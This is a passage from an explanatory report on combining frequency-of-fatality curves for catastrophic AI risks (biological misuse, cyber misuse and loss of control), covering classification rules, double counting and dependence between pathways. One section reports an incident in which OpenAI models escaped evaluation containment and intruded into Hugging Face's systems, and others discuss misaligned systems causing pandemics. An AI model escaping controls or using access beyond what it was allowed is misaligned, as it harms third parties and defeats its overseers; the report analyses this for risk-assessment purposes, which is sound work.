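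An F-N curve, however, must use the trigger as the cause. An analyst can estimate how many avalanches occur in a year, but a steep slope isn't an event and has no frequency. Competitive pressure still belongs in the analysis as a condition that raises many frequencies together. A workable rule is to trace causes back to the earliest step that was specific to the event and that someone could have recognised as unsafe at the time. By that rule, the initiating cause in the Uber case is the disabled brake rather than the chief executive's review of the unit.

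In the case of the stolen model, it's better to treat the theft as a background condition and start each scenario at the next departure from safe conditions. That could be a person's decision to use the stolen model in an attack, which is misuse, or the model's first action against the thieves' instructions, which is loss of control. The theft came first, was specific, and would be recognised by everyone as unsafe, so it would ordinarily be the initiating cause and put the scenario under cyber misuse. But one theft could lead to dozens of unrelated attacks over several years, which would then all merge into a single enormous event. Treating the theft as background is also partly a matter of convenience, because a team that studies attacks on hospitals and power grids is unlikely to have any estimate of what a runaway model would do.

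The rule can also fail in cases of recruitment, if nobody can tell whether the user or the system initiated the plan. A user with violent fantasies and a system that encourages them might arrive at a plan over months of conversation without either having clearly proposed it.

Initiating cause only separates misuse from loss of control. The analyst still needs the means of harm to divide misuse into biological and cyber, so in practice the assignment takes two steps:

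| Initiating cause | Biological means | Cyber means | Any other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's malicious decision | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Outside the profile |
| A system acting against instructions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |

Some human attacks combine two means. If hackers sabotage a laboratory's containment to release a pathogen, the pathogen causes the deaths, so the scenario belongs under biological misuse.

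### Mixed categories and earlier classifications

A separate mixed category avoids most of these arguments, and it keeps the total correct if each mixed scenario is removed from the other lists. But if the worst scenarios all involve both a malicious person and a misaligned system, putting them in the mixed category leaves a profile that shows little about the risk from either misuse or misalignment. It can also leave no team responsible for those scenarios. Shah and colleagues suggest that the defences for mixed cases should include those from each component area, which at least gives both teams a reason to keep working on them.

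The largest attempt at sorting AI risks by cause needed a category of this kind. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe a database at MIT that by March 2026 held 1,725 risks taken from 74 documents. Where a document gave enough detail, they recorded three things about each risk:

- **Entity** is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.
- **Intent** is whether the outcome is one that the entity expected in pursuing a goal.
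- **Timing** is whether the risk occurs before or after the system's deployment.

Each risk gets exactly one value per variable, and "other" is always an option. For entity, 42% of the risks are coded as AI, 38% as human and 21% as "other".

A misaligned system that causes a pandemic fits the scheme well as an intentional, post-deployment risk caused by AI, since the definition of intent covers machines as well as people. A case with recruited human helpers would probably go under "other", which also holds risks whose source doesn't specify who caused them. An analyst building a combined profile should separate these two groups, since a team can research a missing cause. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that dividing causes between humans and AI is a simplification, since many risks come from both together. They also haven't tested whether independent users would sort new risks in the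 same way.

The repository's second classification, by domain, allows overlap. A risk can belong to both "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" and "AI pursuing its own goals", which are two of the 24 subdomains. This overlap is useful for searching the database, but adding up the subdomains could count the same risk twice. Reading any of the percentages as frequencies would be a worse mistake, because they are based on counts of risk descriptions in documents.

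*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a forum essay written in 2023 for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, goes further by assigning probabilities to its classes of catastrophe. It tries to divide all catastrophes from artificial general intelligence (AGI, here AI that can do any economically valuable cognitive task as well as a human professional) into classes that do not overlap and together cover every case. It assumes that AGI arrives by 2070.

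The model starts with a 26% chance of an AGI-related catastrophe, based on forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus and an estimate of when AGI will arrive. A tree then splits the possible worlds into 16 endpoints by whether competition is intense or mild, whether progress is fast or slow, whether one AI system or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. Estimates of how much of the risk at each endpoint involves loss of control, and of how often humanity would recover, give a 5.7% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance of one without it, for a total of 11.7%.

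Those two figures can be added because no catastrophe is counted in both. The branches of the tree exclude each other, since competition can't be both intense and mild. The split between loss of control and everything else has no such basis, and the essay acknowledges that it assumes the two are exclusive. A misaligned AI that damages public debate until a nuclear war breaks out would count under loss of control only because the essay puts mixed cases there. If mixed cases made up 1.5 percentage points of the 5.7% for loss of control, moving them to the other category would change the split to 4.2% and 7.5% and leave the total the same. The essay's choice is to its credit, because it weakens the case for its own conclusion that funders should pay more attention to risks other than loss of control.

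Starting from a total and dividing it into shares keeps double counting from inflating the result, because the shares have to add up to 100%. But nobody has a trustworthy estimate of the total for AI, so most teams will have to start from the separate lists.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A real incident in July 2026 raised the question of which pathway it belonged to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations, and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

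The Hugging Face intrusion did harm through a cyberattack, but its cause was a failure of control. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face* both call it a cyberattack. OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

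Sorting by human intent gives a less clear answer. The testers wanted the models to exploit software flaws inside a closed environment, but nobody asked for an attack on another company. TechTarget reports that no human operator was involved, and quotes the chief executive of Hugging Face as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. That rules out misuse. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to OpenAI, the models had no malicious intent either and were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". An analyst who sorted incidents by malice would therefore be unable to classify the break-in. Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment works better here, since it requires only that a system knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent, and they interpret "knowingly" very broadly.

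Sorting by initiating cause puts the intrusion under loss of control, although the starting point is debatable. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the break-in. Fortune notes that the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed only the events of 7 to 13 July, so anyone relying on their review alone would start the chain later. People had also decided to run the models with reduced safeguards. It seems more reasonable to treat that decision as a condition of the test than as the initiating cause, since a developer may need to lower safeguards to find out what a model can do. Even if it were the initiating cause, the event would not count as misuse, because the decision wasn't malicious.

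None of these accounts mentions a death, so the intrusion adds nothing directly to an F-N curve of deaths. It could still distort the curve indirectly, because teams that estimate the rate of rare disasters from records of small incidents will want to include it. If the cyber team and the loss-of-control team both do, their data will already count it twice before anyone adds up the curves.

### Scenarios that every team leaves out

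The opposite error is to leave a scenario out because each team assumes the other will count it. This could easily have happened with the intrusion. Murray and colleagues' formula for cyber misuse starts from the number of attackers, so an intrusion with no human attacker adds zero to the cyber estimate. If the loss-of-control estimate is only qualitative, the intrusion adds zero there too.

Pandemics caused by AI systems can go uncounted in the same way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* characterises chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as intentional and caused by humans. A biosecurity team that worked from this description would leave out an outbreak that no person intended. The forum essay lists engineered pandemics among the risks that do not involve loss of control, so a loss-of-control team skimming that list might assume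 that another team was covering pandemics. The essay's own rule would have included the scenario, but it can be missed when the two teams take their definitions from different documents.

Papers also narrow their scope for good reasons. *Misalignment or misuse?* excludes outsiders who steal model weights, though it notes their importance. Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes and structural risks. They argue that severe harm from AI mistakes is much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing works well when there is no adversary. A total for society built from studies like these omits any risk that all of them exclude. On average, the risk documents in the MIT repository covered only eight of its 24 subdomains.

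A list meant to be exhaustive can still omit a large risk. A commenter on the forum essay pointed out that its list of risks without loss of control left out cybersecurity, and one author replied that they probably hadn't thought about it. Because the model started from a fixed total, the omission could distort only the shares. The same omission would have lowered the total in a profile built by adding lists of risks.

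A missing scenario is harder to find than a duplicate, which anyone can spot by reading both lists side by side. The best check is to assign a responsible team to every cell in the grid of causes and means before estimating begins. Some cases will still fit none of the rows. For example, if an AI agent misreads a sensor and a pathogen escapes, no person was malicious and the system was trying to follow its instructions. The grid doesn't cover this case, though the broad wording on loss of control in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice might. The analyst can add a row for mistakes or leave them out, but should state which.

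### Correcting the invented example

The invented example contains a duplicate. Suppose that both the biosecurity team and the loss-of-control team have listed a pandemic caused by a misaligned system, with an invented frequency of 0.00004 a year and at least 10 million deaths. At N = 10 million, the three invented rows add up to

0 + 0.00005 + 0.0002 = 0.00025 events a year.

Taking away one of the two copies gives the correct total:

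0.00025 − 0.00004 = 0.00021 events a year.

The uncorrected total is 19% too high. At N = 10, the same duplicate inflates the total by only about 0.15%, from 0.02696 to 0.027. The correction subtracts the same 0.00004 at every N up to 10 million, so duplicates among the most severe scenarios cause nearly all their proportional error in the tail, where the total is small.

This subtraction is a case of inclusion-exclusion, the standard rule for the size of overlapping sets. Let B, C and L stand for the biological, cyber and loss-of-control lists, and let F_BL(N) be the frequency of scenarios with at least N deaths that are on both the biological and the loss-of-control lists. Then

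F(N) = F_B + F_C + F_L − F_BC − F_BL − F_CL + F_BCL.

The last term covers scenarios on all three lists, such as a misaligned system that hacks into a laboratory and releases a pathogen. Adding the lists counts such a scenario three times, and subtracting the three overlaps between pairs removes it three times. This leaves it out of the total, so the analyst has to add it back once.

The formula assumes that both teams gave the shared scenario the same frequency and severity. If one team estimated 0.00002 and the other 0.00006, they must agree on a figure before subtracting it. A single register is therefore usually easier than the formula. Each scenario gets one line, with one agreed frequency and one severity, and the pathways are labels on that line. The analyst then adds up the lines, so a scenario with two labels still counts once.

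An analyst who has only the finished curves, and can't see which scenarios went into them, can still put an upper limit on the error, because the overlap between two lists can't be larger than the smaller list. At N = 10 million the biological list comes to 0.00005 and the cyber list is empty, so the correct total must lie between 0.0002 and 0.00025, and the simple sum is at most 25% too high. With three lists of equal size, the simple sum could be three times the correct total if every scenario were on all of them. An error of 19% is small compared with the uncertainty in the frequencies themselves, which for biological attacks can be a factor of a hundred.

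The assignment has a bigger effect on each pathway's apparent share of the risk. The table gives the invented frequencies at N = 10 million for three ways of assigning the shared pandemic.

| Shared pandemic assigned to | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Mixed | Total | Loss of control's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | none | 0.00021 | 95% |
| Biological misuse | 0.00005 | 0.00016 | none | 0.00021 | 76% |
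| A mixed category | 0.00001 | 0.00016 | 0.00004 | 0.00021 | 76% |

The total is the same in every row, but the share of biological misuse is 24% if the shared pandemic is counted there and 5% if it is counted elsewhere. A government dividing a budget between biosecurity and AI control could easily make the mistake of cutting biosecurity because of the 5%. Vaccines and disease surveillance work against a pathogen whoever released it. In this example they could help against pandemics with a combined frequency of 0.00005 a year, five times the frequency left in the biological category when the shared pandemic is counted elsewhere. Anyone who publishes the shares should therefore give the assignment rule with them and list the shared scenarios by name.

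From here on, the invented example follows the rule of initiating cause and assigns the pandemic to loss of control. The loss-of-control and cyber rows do not change, but the invented frequencies for biological misuse fall to 0.00496 a year at N = 10, 0.00196 at N = 1,000, 0.00046 at N = 100,000 and 0.00001 at N = 10 million.

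## Adding the curves

Once each scenario appears exactly once, combining the pathways is mostly addition. The combined exceedance frequency at N is the sum of the frequencies of all scenarios that kill at least N people. If the death toll of a scenario is uncertain, only part of its frequency counts:

F(N) = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ(N).

Here fᵢ is the frequency of scenario i, and pᵢ(N) is the chance that it kills at least N people if it happens. For example, a grid failure that happens once in 100 years on average, with a 30% chance of killing at least 1,000 people, adds 0.003 to F(1,000). The analyst can add the scenarios in any order, such as first within each pathway and then across pathways.

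Chemical engineers do this by computer. For each possible leak, the program calculates the frequency and casualties for every combination of weather class and wind direction, and adds each result to a running table. With six weather classes and twelve wind directions, one leak becomes 72 scenarios.

### Why the sum doesn't require independence

Expected frequencies can be added even if the pathways are closely linked. Imagine 10,000 versions of next year, of which 100 have one biological attack and 100 have one cyberattack. The table shows three ways the attacks could coincide.

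| The two attacks | Total events | Years with at least one | Years with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never happen in the same year | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Are independent | 200 | 199 | 1 |
| Always happen in the same year | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Every row has 200 events, so the expected frequency is always 0.02 a year. This follows from the linearity of expectation, as long as each event counts only once. Dependence changes how the events cluster into bad years, but not their expected frequency.

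### Adding at the same number of deaths

The analyst adds the curves vertically by choosing a number of deaths and adding the frequencies at that number. An analyst could mistakenly choose a frequency and add the deaths instead, especially if each team has reported the death toll it expects to be exceeded once in 1,000 years.

In the invented example, cyber misuse and loss of control each have a frequency of 0.001 a year at N = 1,000. Adding the curves vertically gives 0.002 events a year with at least 1,000 deaths. Adding them horizontally gives 0.001 events a year with at least 2,000 deaths, which would be right only if the two disasters always happened together and counted as one.

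Adding the curves horizontally, by summing the deaths at each frequency, can make the total frequency too high or too low. For two identical curves on which the frequency falls by a factor of 100 for every tenfold increase in deaths, this method gives twice the correct total. If the frequency falls by a factor of only about three, the result is about 30% too low.

With the duplicate pandemic removed, the invented example adds up as follows.

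| Invented F(N), events per year | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| Biological misuse | 0.00496 | 0.00196 | 0.00046 | 0.00001 |
| Loss of control | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| **Total** | **0.02696** | **0.00396** | **0.00097** | **0.00021** |
| One about every | 37 years | 250 years | 1,000 years | 4,800 years |

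The bottom row of frequencies is the combined profile. On logarithmic axes, it runs close to the curve for whichever pathway is highest. The sum of three curves is at most three times the highest, so the gap is never more than about half the distance between one power of ten and the next.

Real teams may not report their estimates at the same values of N, so the analyst has to fill in the gaps before adding. A common way is to draw a straight line between two points on logarithmic axes. In this invented example, that gives frequencies at N = 10,000 of 0.0001 for cyber misuse, 0.00095 for biological misuse and 0.00071 for loss of control, or 0.00176 in total. Drawing the line between the two totals instead gives 0.00196, about 12% more. It's better to fill in each pathway separately, because the combined curve may not be straight where the separate curves have very different slopes.

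### The chance of at least one event

F(N) is a frequency, not a probability. If events arrive independently at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process, then

probability of at least one event in a year = 1 − exp(−F(N)).

At N = 10, the invented total of 0.02696 events a year gives an annual probability of at least one event of 2.66%, nearly equal to the rate. Over 30 years at a constant rate, the expected number of events is 0.81, but the probability of at least one is only 55%, because some 30-year periods contain two or more.

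Anterola and colleagues use both kinds of sum in their work on cyber misuse. They add the expected harm from different kinds of attack. But to find the chance that an attacker gets into a network by either phishing or exploiting a software flaw, they use 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the two methods' chances of success. With invented chances of 30% and 20%, the attacker gets in 44% of the time. Simple addition would give 50%, because it double-counts the 6% of cases in which both methods would work.

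### The year's total deaths

The total number of deaths in a year is harder to calculate, because both the number of events and the death toll of each one vary. Statisticians call this total a compound Poisson sum and usually calculate it by simulation. A computer draws a number of events for the year, draws a death toll for each, records the total, and repeats the process for perhaps a million simulated years.

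To keep the invented example simple, suppose that every event kills the smallest number of people in its band, which is 10, 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million. The average is then about 2,180 deaths a year, but the median is zero because 97% of years have no event. Nearly all of the average comes from about 210 events in the million simulated years that kill 10 million people each.

A short simulation could miss these events. A 10,000-year run would contain about two on average, and roughly one run in eight would contain none. The estimated average from a run with none would be about 80 deaths a year instead of 2,180, and nothing in the output would reveal the error.

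Insurers draw two loss curves. The occurrence exceedance curve gives the probability that the largest single loss in a year exceeds a given amount. The aggregate exceedance curve gives the probability that the year's total loss exceeds that amount. An insurer needs the occurrence curve to price a policy that pays out when any one hurricane costs more than a fixed sum, and the aggregate curve to judge whether it could survive a year with several hurricanes.

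An F-N curve gives the occurrence version, since 1 − exp(−F(N)) is the probability that the year's deadliest event kills at least N people. The aggregate curve can be much higher. Suppose attacks that kill exactly 60 people happen twice a year on average. No attack kills 100, so F(100) is zero. But 59% of years have two or more attacks, and therefore at least 120 deaths.

In the main invented example, the two curves almost coincide because two or more events would happen in the same year only about once in 2,800 years. That figure depends on the events being independent. If one condition could set off several attacks, years with more than one event would be more common, and a government planning its hospital capacity or emergency budget would also need the aggregate curve.

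### Means add, medians don't

So far each frequency has been a single number, but experts are usually unsure of their estimates. When an analyst asks for a best guess, the expert often gives a median, the value they think is as likely to be too high as too low, and medians can't simply be added.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of three pathways has a 60% chance of a true frequency of zero and a 40% chance of a true frequency of 0.01 a year. Each median is zero, so the medians add up to zero. But if the three uncertainties are independent, the chance that all three frequencies are zero is only 22%, and the median of the total is 0.01. Each mean is 0.004, and the mean of the total is the sum of the three means, 0.012.

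With real estimates, the mean can be many times the median. Analysts often describe uncertainty about a frequency with a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. If an expert's 90% range runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, the mean is 2.7 times the median. If the range runs from a hundredth of the median to a hundred times the median, which is not absurd for biological attacks, the mean is 50 times the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths are medians, so adding them to medians for other pathways would probably make the total too low.

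Adding the 95th percentile of each pathway usually overstates the 95th percentile of the total, because it assumes that the experts have underestimated every pathway at once. The proper method is to draw one frequency for each pathway from its range, add the draws, and repeat this many times. The analyst can then read any percentile from the resulting totals.

A single expert can dominate a mean. If nine experts say 0.0001 and a tenth says 0.1, the mean is about 0.01, a hundred times what nine of them believe. Some analysts prefer the group's median for this reason. The concern is fair, but analysts should settle how to pool opinions within each pathway before adding the pathways together. An analyst who decides to give the tenth expert less weight can say so and then add the resulting means.

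### The loss model in *Dark Speculation*

*Dark Speculation* builds its account of AI risk on the same compound Poisson sum. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_k,

where k is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. Every kind of catastrophe has its own frequency λ and mean loss ξ, so the expected yearly loss from all of them is the sum of λ × ξ.

The paper divides total losses into those from events that have already happened, events that someone has imagined, and events that nobody has thought of. A list of scenarios can cover only the first two, so its sum would be a lower limit on the true total even if every estimate were correct.

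The paper proposes extending the list with a method from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One request described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of caesium-137 and a light wind from the south-west. One group would write AI scenarios in similar detail, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost.

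An analyst who skips this exercise and notices only a fraction π of the imaginable risk will underestimate the expected annual loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ is the frequency of events and ξ is the loss per event. With invented values of 25% for π, one event per 100 years for λ and $10 billion for ξ, the underestimate is $75 million a year.

The model can add risks only if the events are "disjoint and articulable". Disjoint means that no event falls under two entries, which a single register of scenarios ensures. Articulable means that people can describe the event precisely enough to assign it a probability. "AI causes a disaster" is not articulable, because two underwriters could imagine different disasters and give it very different probabilities.

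Using detailed scenarios can inflate the total frequency, because people find it hard to distinguish between very small probabilities and might put down 1 in 10,000 for anything that seems extremely unlikely. If 500 scenarios each get that figure, they add up to 0.05 events a year, and splitting every scenario in two would double the total. The paper argues that independent underwriters would be sceptical enough to give implausible scenarios very low frequencies. That seems reasonable, but the paper assumes it in the model and doesn't test it on real underwriters.

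The paper proposes publishing only a frequency and a mean loss for each risk. Drawing an F-N curve would also require the spread of losses.

### Canvey Island

The closest precedent for a combined profile is a study of the whole industrial area at Canvey Island, on the Thames estuary. In the early 1970s two oil companies had permission to build refineries there. A public inquiry into whether to revoke one of the permissions led to the study, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, which calls it the most comprehensive hazard assessment of non-nuclear installations in the United Kingdom. Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, reports that the Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority did the work for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

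The study had to cover very different hazards. *Quantitative Assessment and Reliability Engineering of Major Hazard Plants* (Lees, 1982) describes it as effectively a set of hazard assessments, for events such as a storage vessel failure, a pipeline break and a rail crash. Such events had happened before, though generally without the worst consequences, so the team could take their frequencies from historical records.

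Lees contrasts this with the Rasmussen Report on nuclear reactors, which dealt with a disastrous meltdown that had never happened. Its team had to calculate the frequency of a meltdown from component failure rates, using fault trees, which are diagrams that show how small failures combine into a large one. Biological misuse and loss of control are closer to Rasmussen's problem, but nobody has failure rates for their components. Canvey is therefore a good precedent for adding the curves, but a much weaker one for estimating them.

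HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) reports that, after safety improvements, the estimated chance of an accident at Canvey with more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year. This gives one point on a curve for the whole complex, F(1,500) = 0.0002, although the casualties include serious injuries as well as deaths. HSE calls the estimate conservative, meaning it is more likely to be too high than too low. Adding such estimates carries the caution into the total, so if every part is five times too high, the total is too. The second Canvey report (1981) used a revised method and found rather lower risks.

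The studies also compared the area's risk with and without the proposed plants. *Respective Risks of Different Energy Sources*, an article in the International Atomic Energy Agency's bulletin, gives figures for an individual's yearly risk of death. These figures add in the same way as F-N curves, although they are a different measure.

| Deaths per million people per year | Before improvements | After improvements |
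|---|---|---|
| Existing plants | 530 | 130 |
| Existing and proposed plants | 920 | 140 |
| Added by the proposed plants | 390 | 10 |

The figures in *Respective Risks of Different Energy Sources* fit the conclusion the government gave Parliament. According to Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock* (1979), HSE found that no plant needed to close if the owners made the recommended improvements, and that changes to the new developments could remove most of the risk they would add.

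HSE later applied the same reasoning to nuclear power and estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would be about as likely to kill some hundreds of people as the installations at Canvey. For 20 reactors to match a total chance of 1 in 5,000 a year, each would need a chance of about 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE noted that it couldn't include French reactors, although an accident at some of them could affect southern Britain. A national AI profile would have a similar gap if it left out models from foreign developers.

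### Checking the sum against a separate total

One way to test a sum is to ask experts to estimate the total directly and compare the two. The question has to use the same number of deaths, period and definition of an event as the sum. It's best to ask people who haven't yet estimated the parts, since anyone who has can add them up.

The Forecasting Research Institute published the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2023. Participants, including superforecasters and subject experts, estimated the chances by 2100 of human extinction and of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median estimates for three causes and for all causes combined.

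| Median estimate by 2100 | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Sum of these three | 6.9% | 23% | 0.46% | 4.6% |
| Total, asked separately | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

For extinction, the superforecasters' three medians add up to less than half of their separate total. Other causes may explain some of the gap, but a sum of medians would tend to fall short even if these were the only causes. For catastrophe, the experts' three figures add up to more than their total, partly because more than one catastrophe could happen by 2100. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be 21%, close to the experts' total of 20%. The expert columns also combine the views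 of different people, because the experts for each cause were specialists in that subject.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, both by source and in total. He defines such a catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. His largest estimates are 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-caused risks and 1 in 50 for other human-caused risks. He puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each, and natural risks add very little. These estimates add up to 19%, or combine to 17.8% if the risks are treated as independent. Ord's own total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%.

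Ord warns that his numbers don't add up exactly and that each could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so the differences between these totals mean little. Their agreement isn't strong evidence either, because Ord chose both the parts and the total. His estimate for unforeseen risks, which is as large as the one for engineered pandemics, is more useful because it puts a number on the events that *Dark Speculation* says no list can include.

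An analyst could do the same in a combined profile. Suppose experts put the total for the invented example at 0.002 events a year at N = 100,000, about twice the pathways' sum of 0.00097. The analyst would first check whether the parts were medians, then look for missing scenarios. If the gap remained, the analyst could make the two figures agree by adding a separate row for unlisted scenarios, with a frequency of 0.00103. Doubling all three pathways would also close most of the gap, but this assumes the missing risk is split among them in the same proportions as the known risk.

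## Allowing for dependence between pathways

Adding the pathways' estimates gives the right average frequencies however strongly the pathways are linked, but only if each estimate already accounts for those links. This is hard when separate teams make the estimates. For example, a biosecurity team that assumes hospitals are working will underestimate the harm from a pandemic that begins during a cyberattack on hospitals.

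A single correlation can't represent these links, because "dependence" covers at least four different things, and each changes the result in its own way.

| Kind of dependence | Example | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Thieves publish a model's weights | One multiplier on all the rates | More years with several disasters |
| One pathway worsens another | A cyberattack disables the response to an epidemic | A probability that an event escalates | A higher tail |
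| Substitution | An attacker who can't get a pathogen turns to hacking | Attackers choose between routes | One pathway falls and another rises |
| Shared ignorance | The same experts estimate all three pathways | Joint draws of the uncertain inputs | A wider range for the total, and sometimes a higher mean |

### Common causes

If thieves publish a model's weights, people planning biological attacks and people planning cyberattacks can both run it without the developer's monitoring, and nobody can shut down every copy. A trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training may work for questions about pathogens as well as questions about malware. General progress in AI is more gradual but affects all three pathways, since a model that makes fewer mistakes on long tasks is more useful to any attacker and could do more damage if it stopped following instructions.

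The simplest model multiplies every rate by the same random number. In any one year,

rate of pathway i = M × λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the pathway's average rate and M takes the same value for all pathways. If M averages one, the average curve stays where it was.

In the invented example, suppose that M is 7 in one year out of ten and 1/3 in the other years. Its average is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 1, so F(N) does not change at any N. With F(1,000) at 0.00396, the rate of events with at least 1,000 deaths is 0.0277 in a bad year and 0.00132 in an ordinary one. Events still arrive independently within each year, so the chance of two or more at a rate λ is 1 − (1 + λ)exp(−λ). Averaging over the two kinds of year gives

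0.1 × 0.000377 + 0.9 × 0.00000087 = 0.0000385.

| Invented example | Same rate every year | One bad year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Events with 1,000 or more deaths, per year | 0.00396 | 0.00396 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 0.395% | 0.392% |
| Chance of two or more in a year | 0.0000078 | 0.0000385 |
| Two or more events with at least 10 deaths | One year in 2,800 | One year in 620 |

The chance of two large events in a year rises fivefold. At low rates, this chance is about half the square of the rate, and M² averages 0.1 × 49 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 5. About 98% of the years with two or more large events are bad years. Even so, such a year occurs only about once in 26,000 years, so a reader could reasonably conclude that common causes barely matter here.

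Bad years matter much more if the teams left them out of their estimates. Suppose 0.00396 was the rate in an ordinary year, because each team assumed nobody had stolen any model weights. The rate in bad years would still be 21 times the ordinary rate, so the true average would be (0.9 + 0.1 × 21) × 0.00396 = 0.0119, three times the published figure. Each team should therefore state whether its estimate includes bad years.

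Using one multiplier for every pathway is crude, because leaked weights might help a novice with biology far more than they help a skilled hacker who already has good tools. An analyst can instead give each pathway its own sensitivity β and multiply its rate by M^β, where β = 0 means no effect and β = 1 means the full effect. To keep the average curve in place, the analyst then has to divide by the average of M^β, which is 0.78 in the example when β = 0.5.

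Dependence can also be negative. A cyberattack that killed thousands of people might lead governments to restrict the most capable models, which would lower the rate of biological attacks in later years.

### How far capabilities rise together

The best data on common causes concern capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses weighted sums of benchmark scores to account for as much as possible of the variation between models. The first sum accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Models scored high on a second, much weaker component if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component, the "Claudiness" of the title, were all versions of Anthropic's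 Claude.

Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories. Some of this correlation arises because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with sparse data over long periods will show higher correlations for this reason. This is less of a problem here than in a comparison of today's models, because progress over time is the common cause that a risk analyst wants to know about.

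Epoch AI offers two explanations for the pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of task, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but in a contingent world a developer could lower the biological risk by leaving virology out of a model's training, without weakening the model elsewhere. That would be much harder in a deep world. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view.

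The twelve benchmarks that carry 80% of the weight in the first component do not test hacking or hands-on laboratory work. The frequency of attacks also depends on who wants to carry them out and what stops them, which no benchmark measures. The data make a positive link between the pathways plausible, but an analyst can't use them to determine whether a bad year should multiply the rates by 7 or by 2.

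### Copulas and ordinary years

When nobody can name the shared cause, statisticians often turn to a copula, a formula that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. For two quantities X and Y,

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(u, v),

where u is the chance that X is at most x, v is the chance that Y is at most y, and C is the copula. In a simulation, the copula produces linked percentiles, such as the 97th for cyber deaths and the 91st for biological deaths, and the analyst looks up the number of deaths at each one.

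Two copulas can be hard to tell apart using data from ordinary years, yet give very different probabilities of joint extremes. One example is a Gaussian copula and a Student's t copula with four degrees of freedom, both with a correlation of 0.5. Given that cyber deaths have reached some rare level, the chance that biological deaths have reached an equally rare level approaches about 25% under the t copula as the level gets rarer. Under the Gaussian copula, that chance approaches zero.

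In the invented example, M is 1/3 in nine years out of ten, and the pathways are independent in those years. Someone who measured the correlation in those years alone would find none, although every rate is 21 times higher in the bad years. A ten-year record would include no bad years about 35% of the time, and a five-year record about 59% of the time. Capable general-purpose models haven't existed for long, so any record that includes their effects is short.

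It therefore seems better to name the common cause and estimate how often it occurs. A security specialist may have a view on the chance that somebody steals a leading model's weights next year, but probably has none on the correlation between deaths from epidemics and deaths from cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues take this approach within their cyber models, which are Bayesian networks (diagrams that link events by conditional probabilities). If an attacker's skill affects several steps of an attack, the analyst can add skill to the diagram as a common parent of those steps. Murray and colleagues mention copulas as an alternative but chose not to use them, for simplicity.

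### One disaster making another worse

A cyberattack during an epidemic could delay test results, close hospital wards or stop vaccine deliveries. An epidemic could also leave too few engineers well enough to repair a damaged power grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the example of an intrusion into energy infrastructure that cuts power to AI systems armed forces use for surveillance and for advice on decisions.

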